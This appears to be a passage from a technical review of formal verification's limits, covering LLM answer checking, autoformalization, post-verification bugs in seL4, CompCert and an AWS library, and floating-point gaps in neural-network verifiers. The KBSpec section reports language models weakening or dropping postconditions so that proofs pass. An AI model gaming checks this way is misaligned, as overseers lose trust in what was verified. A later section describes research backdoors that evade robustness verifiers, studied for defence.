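| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 89.2% |

The version with 99.4% soundness left 962 of 1,131 correct answers, or 85%, unconfirmed. Soundness counts every refusal to approve as a success, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also report the share of correct answers approved.

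About one approval in 18 was wrong (last column), which is the figure that matters to someone relying on an approval. That share depends on how often the chatbot errs. If the measured error rates carried over, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong, and about 11% for one that is wrong half the time. These estimates are rough because each pair ran three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four pairs. An and colleagues also warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes of real chatbots.

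The wording of the AWS launch announcement does not match these results. In An and colleagues' table, the 99.4% version had an accuracy of 42.4% and detected 14.9% of the correct responses. If the announcement refers to soundness, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is the wrong description.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does real harm in finance or healthcare, while an unconfirmed answer can be revised or passed to staff. That is reasonable if staff have time for the extra cases. Revision also leaves fewer of them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the validity of the revised answers was judged by the checker itself, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. On the ConditionalQA data, with the panel of judges as the ground truth, soundness after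 up to ten rounds was 89.9%. The panel often rejects correct answers, so the true soundness may be higher.

Approval also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The check might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

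### Mistranslated steps in HERMES

In *HERMES*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people check translations of mathematics directly. Their system lets a language model pause while solving a problem and submit one reasoning step for verification. A second model writes the step as a Lean statement, which must compile. The system then translates the statement back into English, and a language model judges whether it matches the original step. If it does, a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The system reports to the first model whether the step was proved, disproved or left undecided, and the model uses that result to continue.

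This feedback improves accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 50% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, without HERMES and 70% with it. Some of the benefit comes from repairing translations that visibly fail. When Ospanov and colleagues allowed four attempts at translation instead of one, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on a harder benchmark rose from 16.6% to 30.3%.

The audit covered translated steps that had compiled and passed the back-translation check, since the prover receives no others, so it measured errors that these filters miss. Experts judged 86% of the steps faithful on MATH, an easier set of problems, and 80% on AIME. DeepSeek-V3.2 requested an average of 5.5 checks per MATH problem and 10.4 per AIME problem. If translation errors were independent, every step checked would be translated faithfully in about 44% of MATH problems and 10% of AIME problems.

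The final answers are right far more often than that because the language model uses the verdicts as advice and can reach a correct answer despite a bad check. HERMES is good evidence that Lean feedback improves answers, but a set of "proved" verdicts is not a proof of the solution. The audit also does not show how many *proved* steps were mistranslated, because half of its sample was steps the prover had failed to prove and the published percentages combine the two halves.

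Mistranslations could also spread through HERMES's memory, which stores verified steps and supplies them as hypotheses for later ones. Suppose a step is false, but Lean proves a mistranslated version that is true. If the system later translates the stored step accurately, the next proof will include a false hypothesis.

### How the choice of test sentences affects accuracy

Some published accuracy figures are much higher. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for statements about the order of events. It collects formulas from several generators, converts them into automata (simple state machines) and uses the differences between them to steer the generators towards one answer. It was 96.4% and 100% accurate on the two strictest test sets. Before these tests, the researchers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

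Filtering out ambiguous sentences makes sense for a benchmark, since they have no single correct formula, but companies cannot filter their own policies. An and colleagues worked with an airline policy that offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. The policy has no faithful translation until someone at the airline decides. *NeuroSTAR* describes a further obstacle in driving law, where the formal vocabulary often lacks the terms that the law uses.

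The consequences of a mistranslation also depend on what the system finally accepts. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes an invariant for a program loop and argues for it in English. A second model translates the argument into logic so that a solver can locate bad steps. In a manual review of 108 translated steps, the errors included missing bounds on variables and the instruction "add one to x" written as x = x + 1. In logic, that equation is false for every number, so anything follows from it. These errors only waste effort, because a solver can still check the finished invariant against the program itself.

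### Specifications that are easy to prove

When a language model writes the specification, the verifier has nothing independent to compare it with. In *KBSpec* (Wang and Sun, 2026), language models wrote specifications for Java programs, and the OpenJML verifier checked them against the code. The system stores specifications that passed and repairs that worked, and retrieves similar examples for each new program. If a specification fails, the model can try up to three times to repair it using the verifier's error messages.

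One of Wang and Sun's examples is a method that returns the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. If the language model writes exactly that as the postcondition (the condition that the result must meet) and the verifier cannot prove it, the model could replace it with "the result is not negative". The proof would then succeed, but a method that always returned zero would pass too. In the extreme case, every program passes if the postcondition is simply "true".

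To detect weak specifications, Wang and Sun made small changes to each program that altered its behaviour, producing versions called mutants. A strong specification should fail verification on all of them. Completeness is the share of mutants that do fail. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on 699 programs:

| System | Programs with a verified specification | Average completeness of those specifications |
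|---|---|---|
| KBSpec without the repair rounds | 21.9% | 76.2% |
| SpecGen, the best earlier system | 41.6% | 64.0% |
| KBSpec | 74.0% | 52.1% |

Part of the fall in completeness may come from harder programs, for which even a partial specification is progress. KBSpec still produces more strong specifications than SpecGen, with 177 that failed on at least three quarters of the mutants, compared with SpecGen's 157. Wang and Sun conclude that the higher pass rate comes from broader coverage rather than trivially weak specifications.

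Their own data qualify that conclusion. KBSpec verified 226 more programs than SpecGen, but it also produced 163 more specifications with completeness below one half. Of the repairs KBSpec stored for GPT-5.2, 51.2% dropped or relaxed a postcondition. The verifier checks only whether the code meets the specification, so it passes repairs that give up part of the requirement as well as those that fix the reasoning.

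Completeness also has a limit, because the language model writes these specifications from the code. If the Java method ignored the last number in the list, a specification that described this behaviour exactly could pass verification and fail on every mutant, scoring 100% for completeness even though the behaviour is a bug.

### Repeated translation and back-translation

Automated Reasoning checks use three language models to independently translate each question and answer into logic, and a solver tests whether the translations agree. By default, the system can approve an answer only when all three translations agree. In the ConditionalQA test, this requirement removed 17 of 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of 317 correct ones.

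However, the system does not repeat the translation of the policy. In the refund example, all three language models could translate the customer's dates correctly, and the system would still approve the refusal with full confidence because the shared rule is wrong. Translating the policy several times would expose the error only if the translations differed, and different language models can misread a sentence in the same way. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a Chinese reasoning benchmark, combines translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

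*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) describes a round-trip check on translations. A language model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English and formalises that text again. A solver then compares the two formulas. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. Passing is therefore useful evidence that a translation is faithful, but the rules that passed had also drifted somewhat.

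A round-trip check can miss an error in the first step. If the refund formula wrongly counts from purchase, an accurate back-translation reads "within 30 days of purchase", and formalising that sentence gives the same wrong formula, so the two formulas agree. HERMES's version compares the back-translation with the original text, which can reveal the wrong date if the language model detects the changed word.

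*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) makes the comparison more precise by separately checking whether a formula is sufficient for the text's meaning and whether it is necessary. Its judge accepted 30 such checks across 20 cases. Of those the researchers could settle formally, all but one (96%) held. This rate excludes several accepted checks that they could not settle because relevant facts existed only in prose.

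### Human review and tests that must fail

An expert who compares the refund formula with the policy can catch the wrong date. For reviewers who do not read logic, Automated Reasoning checks can display each rule in English using fixed templates, which avoids a second translation by a language model. An and colleagues tested the effect of review on 62 answers in a case study of an airline's refund policy. After review, the number of bad answers the system wrongly approved fell from 2 to 0 out of 18, and the number of good answers it confirmed rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. However, reviewers had used some of the test items during their work. Even if all 18 bad answers had been new, independent trials, zero wrong approvals would only put the 95% upper limit on the rate of wrong approvals at about 15%.

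Reviewing this one policy took several hours. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 24 hours. The difficult errors often involve two rules from different pages. For example, the airline's policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not take a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated both rules without linking the exception to the general rule, and the solver exposed the conflict when a test question described a passenger who was denied boarding.

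Expert approval does not guarantee that the English and the logic agree. *Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes that experts sign off small units of knowledge, each of which gives the same inference as a plain description, a structured pattern and a formal rule. The example card, which diagnoses a damaged bearing in a wind turbine, is marked "validated", though it may be a simplified illustration. Its pattern requires vibration above 2 g and more than 15 parts per million of iron particles in the oil, with both rising. Its formal rule omits the particle threshold and the requirement that vibration be rising. A turbine with steady vibration of 2.5 g and iron particles rising from 3 to 5 parts per million would therefore satisfy the rule but not the pattern.

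Tests can find such mismatches without anyone reading the formula. One test for the refund policy would be the lamp that arrives on 20 March, where the system must reject the chatbot's refusal. Deterministic checks, such as those in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, find contradictory or vacuous rules, so they would miss the purchase-date rule, which is neither. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proves that a generated specification fits a set of tests, but warns that the translations as a whole have no formal guarantee.

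Tests catch a mistranslated rule only if they include a case where it gives the wrong result. If every test item arrives the day after purchase and is returned within three weeks, the correct and incorrect refund rules give identical results. When a solver has two candidate formulas, it can search for a case where their results differ. Automated Reasoning checks do this when translations of an answer differ. For the two refund rules, the solver would find a customer who is more than 30 days past purchase but within 30 days of delivery, and the shop's manager could say whether she gets a refund.

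## Bugs found in software after it was verified

Most of the proofs and translations described so far are for young systems with few users. Operating-system kernels, compilers and code libraries have a longer history of verification. Some have had machine-checked proofs for well over a decade, so other people have had time to look for faults that the proofs did not rule out. Three well-documented cases are the seL4 kernel, the CompCert compiler and a C library from AWS.

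### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control over the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the first proof of its correctness in July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes that proof and the ones that followed.

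The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each system call does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows.

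The argument matches two descriptions step by step. Let R be a relation that holds between a state σ of the more abstract description and a state s of the more concrete one when both represent the same situation. The team showed that

if R(σ, s) holds and s can step to s′, then σ can step to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If R holds at the start, then by induction the C code always stays within the abstract specification. As with the bill-paying store, the induction needed helper properties. The team proved more than 150 invariants, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Proving invariants took about 80% of the effort in the step between the two specifications.

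Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access control and, in a suitable configuration, has noninterference. Another proof showed that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does, which removed the compiler and linker from the trusted base. That proof uses automatic solvers outside Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the rest, so the whole chain is not strictly a single Isabelle theorem.

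### Defects found by testing and by proof

Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Slides from NICTA (2009) put the total for the project at about 460, with 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. (The slides attribute all 160 to verification, but the number equals the 144 and the 16 combined.)

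About 300 of the 460 were therefore not coding errors. The team found them because it had to prove that the design and the specification agreed. This process corrects a specification only where it conflicts with the design. If both contain the same mistake, they agree and the proof succeeds.

Most of the defects in the C code had simple causes, such as typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change. One involved the interrupt controller, which signals "no interrupt" with the value 255. Most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one line checked for zero instead. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

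The figures of 16 and 144 compare testing and proof at unequal effort, since NICTA's slides list two months of debugging and testing against 12 person-years of kernel verification. More testing would presumably have found more bugs. But formal methods have also exposed bugs in software that had been tested and used for much longer. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an error in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java that a verification team found, and another in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had passed design reviews, code reviews and tests.

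The kernel has a "fast path", a hand-optimised route for short messages between programs, which took 224 processor cycles before it was verified. When the team later verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases, and the checks needed to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227 cycles.

### What the seL4 theorems leave out

In its white paper, the seL4 project calls the kernel "in a very strong sense 'bug free' with respect to its specification". The claim is limited to that specification and depends on the proof's assumptions. As of 2014, Klein and colleagues still assumed that the handwritten assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Their proofs applied to versions for two generations of ARM processor. A version for Intel's x86 processors existed but was unverified, so a user could run a version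 of seL4 that the proofs did not cover.

The best-known failure involved Spectre, an attack that exploits the processor. Böhme (2024) points out in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee four years after the team had proved it. To save time, modern processors predict which way a branch in a program will go and start executing that path before the branch condition has been computed. If the branch depends on a secret, these predictions can cause small timing differences that allow an attacker to work out the secret.

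According to Böhme, nobody knew to require that execution time not depend on secrets, which would mean that Spectre exposed a requirement gap. It can equally count as a model gap, because Klein and colleagues had listed correct hardware among their assumptions, and the processor leaked information in a way that their description of it did not include.

Adding the missing requirement is also difficult. Banning speculative execution of branches that depend on secrets would deal with Spectre. A related attack, Meltdown, requires a different rule, that secrets must not affect how often the processor finds data in its cache. Böhme notes that these rules cover only some of the optimisations that could leak a secret, now or in future processors.

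### Random tests of CompCert

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can make a correct program behave wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in the proof assistant Coq. Its main theorem is that the assembly code it produces has the same observable behaviour as the source, provided that compilation succeeds and the program never does anything for which the C language defines no result, such as reading past the end of an array.

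In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested several compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Testers compile each program with different compilers, run the compiled versions and check whether their outputs differ. According to Ringer and colleagues, Csmith exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source C compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

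This is the closest of the three cases to a controlled comparison, because random programs do not favour either the proven or the unproven parts of a compiler. The comparison is still uneven, because GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and perform many more optimisations, so they have more places for bugs. The count of zero also applies only to CompCert's verified parts. The same tests found faults elsewhere in CompCert, including one that produced memory offsets too large for a PowerPC instruction. That fault did little harm because the assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the output.

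### Most of CompCert's faults were in its last stage

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined every part of CompCert and two of its variants where an error could lead to wrong code despite the proof. They give no total count of faults, but they report that none of the known ones was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, a few were in the formal descriptions of particular processors, and most were in the stage that expands and prints assembly instructions.

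One of the front-end faults involved a program with two arrays called t, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. The line that declared the local t also declared another array, s, with the same size as t. Under the C standard, s should have four bytes, but CompCert used the global t and gave it three. The error occurred in an unverified step that simplifies the source and adds type information, so the verified stages correctly translated the wrong program.

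At the other end of the process, the verified part of CompCert produces a data structure that describes instructions. Ordinary, unverified code turns this into text, with a separate print statement for each instruction. Two of the faults show how little it takes to go wrong:

- Some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third printed their arguments in the wrong order.
- In CompCert-KVX, a variant for a processor made by Kalray, the instruction "nand" printed as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit.

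The assembler accepted both because the text was valid assembly code. The faults went unnoticed because the instructions are rare. CompCert selects the first kind only when a programmer explicitly asks for it. The developers found the second fault by compiling random programs.

Some instructions in the data structure stand for a sequence of simpler instructions, such as one that copies a block of memory. The code that expanded this copy instruction incorrectly tested whether two registers (the processor's small, fast storage locations) were the same. As a result, CompCert could produce wrong code without warning on four processor families.

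### Faulty assumptions that had not yet caused harm

Some of the faults that Monniaux and Boulmé describe had no effect on CompCert's output at the time. The compiler's formal model lists the registers that each shorthand instruction may overwrite. On three processor families, these lists omitted registers that the expanded code used. Apparently no program went wrong, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers.

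A later optimisation could have made the faulty lists harmful. A function that calls no other functions can run faster by leaving its return address in a register instead of saving it to memory. A developer who added this optimisation on two of the processor families could have used the faulty lists to prove it correct. A copy instruction might then have overwritten the return address and made the function return to the wrong place, even though every proof had succeeded.

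The description of CompCert-KVX's processor contained a similar fault. The processor has a special load instruction that returns 0 when the address is invalid, and the formal model specified the same result. But the model treated any address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid, whereas the processor allows access to a whole page. A load from just past the end of a block could therefore return whatever was stored there instead of the 0 that the model specified. The proofs succeeded despite this error, and the developers later changed the specified value to "undefined", which covers any result.

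CompCert's formal model also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, a verified optimisation could therefore remove a program's check for a failed request. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this, but someone could add one without breaking the proof.

Coq, the tool that checks CompCert's proofs, caused fewer problems. It has had about one critical bug a year on average, but none is known to have affected CompCert. For that to happen, a developer would have to trigger the bug by accident, notice nothing odd, and end up with a false theorem about a case so rare that tests also missed it. Monniaux and Boulmé also found no faults from the step that turns Coq code into an executable program. They argue that researchers pay much attention to these parts, but that checking the descriptions of assembly language against real processors would improve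 reliability more.

Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would leave a gap between the two projects' proofs. The projects use different logics, and each has its own formal definition of C. Without a proof that the definitions agree, a program could be correct under one and incorrect under the other. The seL4 team instead checks the output of GCC directly against the team's own definition of C.

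### Faulty specifications in an AWS library

The third case involves a different kind of proof, bounded model checking. AWS maintains aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that much of its other C software uses. Its engineers check the library with a tool called CBMC, using 169 "unit proofs". Each is a short C program that sets up arbitrary inputs satisfying certain assumptions, calls one library function and checks that the required conditions hold afterwards. The checks run automatically as the library changes.

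Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these unit proofs to other tools (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They moved all 169 to SeaHorn, another bounded model checker, and 153 to KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths. The paper's appendix describes seven faults, six of them in the specifications or their supporting code.

| Fault | Why the proof had passed | What exposed the fault |
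|---|---|---|
| The definition of a valid byte buffer used its current length instead of its full capacity | Every correct buffer also satisfied the weaker definition | Allowing requests for memory to fail |
| A helper function treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different | Earlier assumptions ruled out that case | Allowing requests for memory to fail |
| A check for overflow in multiplication tested for overflow in addition | The first factor could only be 0 or the largest possible number | Removing that restriction |
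| A condition in a priority-queue proof used "and" instead of "or" | The condition was never true, so the check behind it never ran | A search for unreachable checks |
| A proof about one type of string assumed the validity condition for another type | The proof assumed less than intended and succeeded anyway | Compiler warnings |
| A stand-in for a function that deletes hash-table entries did not reduce the entry count | It hid a fault in the assumptions about the table | Using the real function |

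The string proof assumed too little, so its result was probably no weaker than intended. The priority-queue fault was worse because the proof established nothing about the property it was meant to check. CBMC's coverage report had shown that the check never ran, but the fault still lasted at least two years.

The multiplication fault shows how restricting inputs can hide a wrong specification. The function takes numbers up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the specification checked whether the sum of the two factors overflowed instead of their product. The engineers had limited the first factor because the full proof took too long to run. If the first factor is the largest possible number and the product overflows, the sum overflows too, so the wrong check gives the right answer. If both factors are 2³³, the product is 2⁶⁶ and overflows, but the sum is 2³⁴ and does not, so the check does not detect the overflow.

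AWS then replaced the faulty check with CBMC's built-in test for overflow in multiplication. But compiling the library for CBMC also replaces the library's own multiplication function with that test. Priya and colleagues point out that the repaired proof therefore checks none of the code that runs in the library.

The seventh fault was in the library, although the main text of the paper reports no new library bugs. A function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros could return "false" for an all-zero block. It read the memory in a way that the C standard leaves undefined, so a compiler could move the read ahead of earlier writes. CBMC had never checked this code because the library replaced it with a special version during verification. SeaHorn analysed the code as compiled and exposed the fault. Priya and colleagues do not know whether it affected any software in use.

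Their report on the byte buffer led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs, and the engineers found and fixed many similar problems. Böhme recommends that researchers do this routinely by looking for a failure that the verification missed, repairing both the program and the verification method, and then looking for the next failure.

### Faults by location

This table groups the faults from all three cases by location. "Environment model" includes the stand-ins used for real functions during a proof.

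| Location | Faults |
|---|---|
| Specification | AWS library: five faulty definitions, assumptions or checks. seL4: no requirement that timing be independent of secrets |
| Environment model | CompCert: incomplete register lists on three processor families, and the wrong result for some loads in one variant. AWS library: one stand-in function |
| Unverified code around the core | CompCert: most of the known faults, in expanding and printing instructions, and two in the front end. seL4: a few in the fast path before the team verified it. AWS library: one function that CBMC never saw |
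| Tools | Coq: about one critical bug a year, with no known effect on CompCert |
| Proved core | CompCert: none. AWS library: no new ones in the code that CBMC examined. seL4: none relative to the specification, according to the project |

People found few or no faults in the proved core and many at its edge. This supports spending effort on the edge, where ordinary methods work well. Random tests exposed the "nand" fault, a compiler warning exposed the wrong string condition, and a systematic test of every print statement would probably have caught the swapped arguments.

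The last row is empty partly by definition, because a fault can appear in the proved core only if the proof itself is wrong. The zeros are therefore mainly evidence that the proof tools worked, since a proof assistant with frequent, easily triggered bugs would have led to faults in that row.

Where researchers look also affects how many faults they find. Monniaux and Boulmé set out to examine CompCert's trusted base, and Priya and colleagues focused particularly on specifications, so both were likely to find faults in those areas. Priya and colleagues add that their methods were far from complete and that they do not know which faults remain, so seven faults across 169 unit proofs is not an error rate for such proofs.

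### The missing comparison with unverified software

None of these cases shows how much a proof improves a system's reliability. Projects that attempt full verification are unusual in other ways. The seL4 team kept its kernel small, avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, and built a working prototype before writing the final code. Some of these choices would probably have reduced bugs even without a proof.

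Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to build and about 20 to prove correct. A fair comparison of proof with testing and review would need a second team to spend those 20 person-years testing and reviewing the same 10,000 lines. Comparing seL4 with an ordinary kernel, or CompCert with GCC, mixes the effect of the proof with the effects of size, design and effort. Bernardi and colleagues point out that when verification finds a bug before release, the engineers fix it, so the failure never happens and can't be counted.

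The faults in the table also differ greatly in how often they would cause a failure. The swapped arguments in CompCert have no effect on a program that never uses the instruction, but they could corrupt the results of every run of a numerical program that depends on it. A list of faults therefore does not give a failure probability without an operational profile.

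## Tests of verified neural networks as they are deployed

The specification of seL4 sets out what every system call should do. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a neural network that recognises traffic signs, because nobody can define in formulas which images show a stop sign. The network's behaviour also depends on thousands or millions of parameters, which are numbers set by training and not by a programmer. Researchers therefore usually verify a narrower property, local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer.

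More exactly, take a classifier N, an example x and a distance ε. N is robust at x if, for every possible input x′,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N gives x′ the same class as x.

For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 steps, each value can take up to 17 levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has up to 17³⁰⁷² neighbours, far too many to test one at a time.

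### Interval propagation and complete search

Interval propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Let x₁ lie in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7].

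These bounds are exact, but the method loses precision when neurons share inputs. Suppose the network also has a second neuron, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which lies in [1.3, 1.7], and the output is y = h₂ − h₁. We want to prove that y stays above 0.65. Subtracting the intervals puts y in [0.6, 1.4], which is too wide to prove this. But the property does hold, because both neurons have positive inputs, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never below 0.8. The interval bound of 0.6 is too low because it combines the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1.1.

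Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, because it answers "unknown" for some true properties. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it reports every true property as true.

A verifier can improve on this in two ways. It can carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, which gives 2x₂ here. This method is usually incomplete too, because when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, it encloses the bend of the ReLU between straight lines. The verifier can also split the problem. Cutting the range of x₁ at 1.0 and propagating intervals through each half shows that y is at least 0.7 in both, which proves the property. Complete verifiers keep splitting until they have proved every piece or found a counterexample, or they pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Like belief revision, complete verification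 can take exponential time in the worst case, even for ReLU networks.

### How the order of addition changes the output

The calculations above use real numbers, whereas computers run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

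A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the machine handles at once, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. Rounding can also break properties of a single function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

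The verifier therefore analyzes a different computation from the one that runs, which is an implementation gap. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the computation it analyzes and unsound for the one that runs. Their argument needs only a sum of fixed numbers, which every neural network contains. To illustrate, 4 + 4 + 10⁸ − 10⁸ is 8 in exact arithmetic. A verifier that adds from left to right meets no rounding and returns the correct interval, [8, 8]. A device that starts with 10⁸ rounds each 4 away and returns 0, which is outside the interval.

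If the verifier had also started with 10⁸, rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, it would have returned [0, 16], which covers both results. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation is sound if the device adds in a fixed order and the verifier follows the same order. When the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would need an order that produces the most extreme result. They prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find such an order, and they suspect that finding one is NP-hard. The more precise methods that carry formulas have the same limit, because they reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum.

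### Networks whose behaviour depends on the machine

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added backdoors to a network that reads handwritten digits. A backdoor is a hidden component that changes the network's answers under a chosen condition. Here the condition was a feature of the computing environment, so no image could reveal it. For two of the backdoored networks, this feature was the number format. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and the other did the reverse.

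The behavior of three more networks depended on the order of addition. The team ran them in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. One of these networks, run with PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

The team then ran eight verification methods, in ten set-ups, on the first 100 test images. A set-up counted as detecting a backdoor only if it certified none of the images.

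| What triggers the backdoor | Environments in which it switched on | Verifier set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The targeted format, by design | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The first row is the most serious in practice, because someone can easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then run it in 32-bit arithmetic. The last row is weaker evidence, since that backdoor never switched on in any environment Szász and colleagues tried. They still count it as a failure because nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use. They acknowledge that the four detections in the third row were partly luck, because the theory gives those methods no guarantee.

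The verifiers guaranteed bounds only on the exact-arithmetic function, and those bounds were correct, but users run the network on a machine that rounds its results. The experiment does not show how often honestly trained networks behave this way, since an attacker built all five. The result matters most to people who download a network from a source they do not trust and rely on a verifier to screen it.

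Researchers had already found related weaknesses. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), constructed images that a verifier wrongly certified because it ignored rounding. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a backdoored network that exploited numerical errors inside a verifier's own solver. A more careful verifier can avoid its own numerical errors, and several methods in the 2025 test detected the 2021 network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help against the newer backdoors, because the verifier would then analyze a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

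### A certifier with an allowance for rounding

The most developed reply so far comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method builds on a fast check. Let the margin be the gap between the score of the winning class and that of a rival, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. No input within ε can overturn the answer if

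margin > L × ε

for every rival. With a margin of 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the check succeeds.

In 2025 Tobler, Syeda and Murray built a certifier of this kind, proved it correct and made it calculate in exact fractions. L is usually an overestimate, so Murray tested whether the extra margin was enough to cover rounding errors in the network itself. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no false certificates for the original networks.

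Murray then altered the parameters, adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard distance. For 24 of those images, the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. The altered versions of the other two networks had 204 and 370 such cases. These are minimum counts because the search could miss some cases. The certifier had no bug, but its proof assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic, much as CompCert's proofs had assumed that a processor returns 0 for certain loads.

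Increasing L cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's new check therefore adds a separate rounding allowance to the right-hand side. In the example above, the certificate remains with an allowance of 0.1 but not with one of 0.3.

Allowances of this type can also account for the order of addition. In the 32-bit format, a textbook bound on the rounding error of a sum is roughly the number of additions times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The bound holds for every order. For 4, 4, 10⁸ and −10⁸ it is about 36, so the computed result must be within about 36 of the true value, 8. That range includes the 0 that the interval [8, 8] missed. The bound is wide because the terms are large. For the same reason, Murray's certifier certifies nothing at the standard distances for the altered networks.

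The allowance for rounding rules out some valid certificates. On the digit classifier, the share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and recovered to 32.95% when Murray measured some of the rounding in advance with a 64-bit run. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are much larger in relation to the distance certified, and rounding grows with the inputs. Network size was not the cause, since a network with the same architecture lost just 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing, which is a serious restriction because many large networks run in 16-bit formats or smaller.

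Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The certifier that produced these figures is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines, so it is part of the trusted base. The theory assumes standard rounding after every operation. Extending it to hardware-specific routines that merge several operations remains future work.

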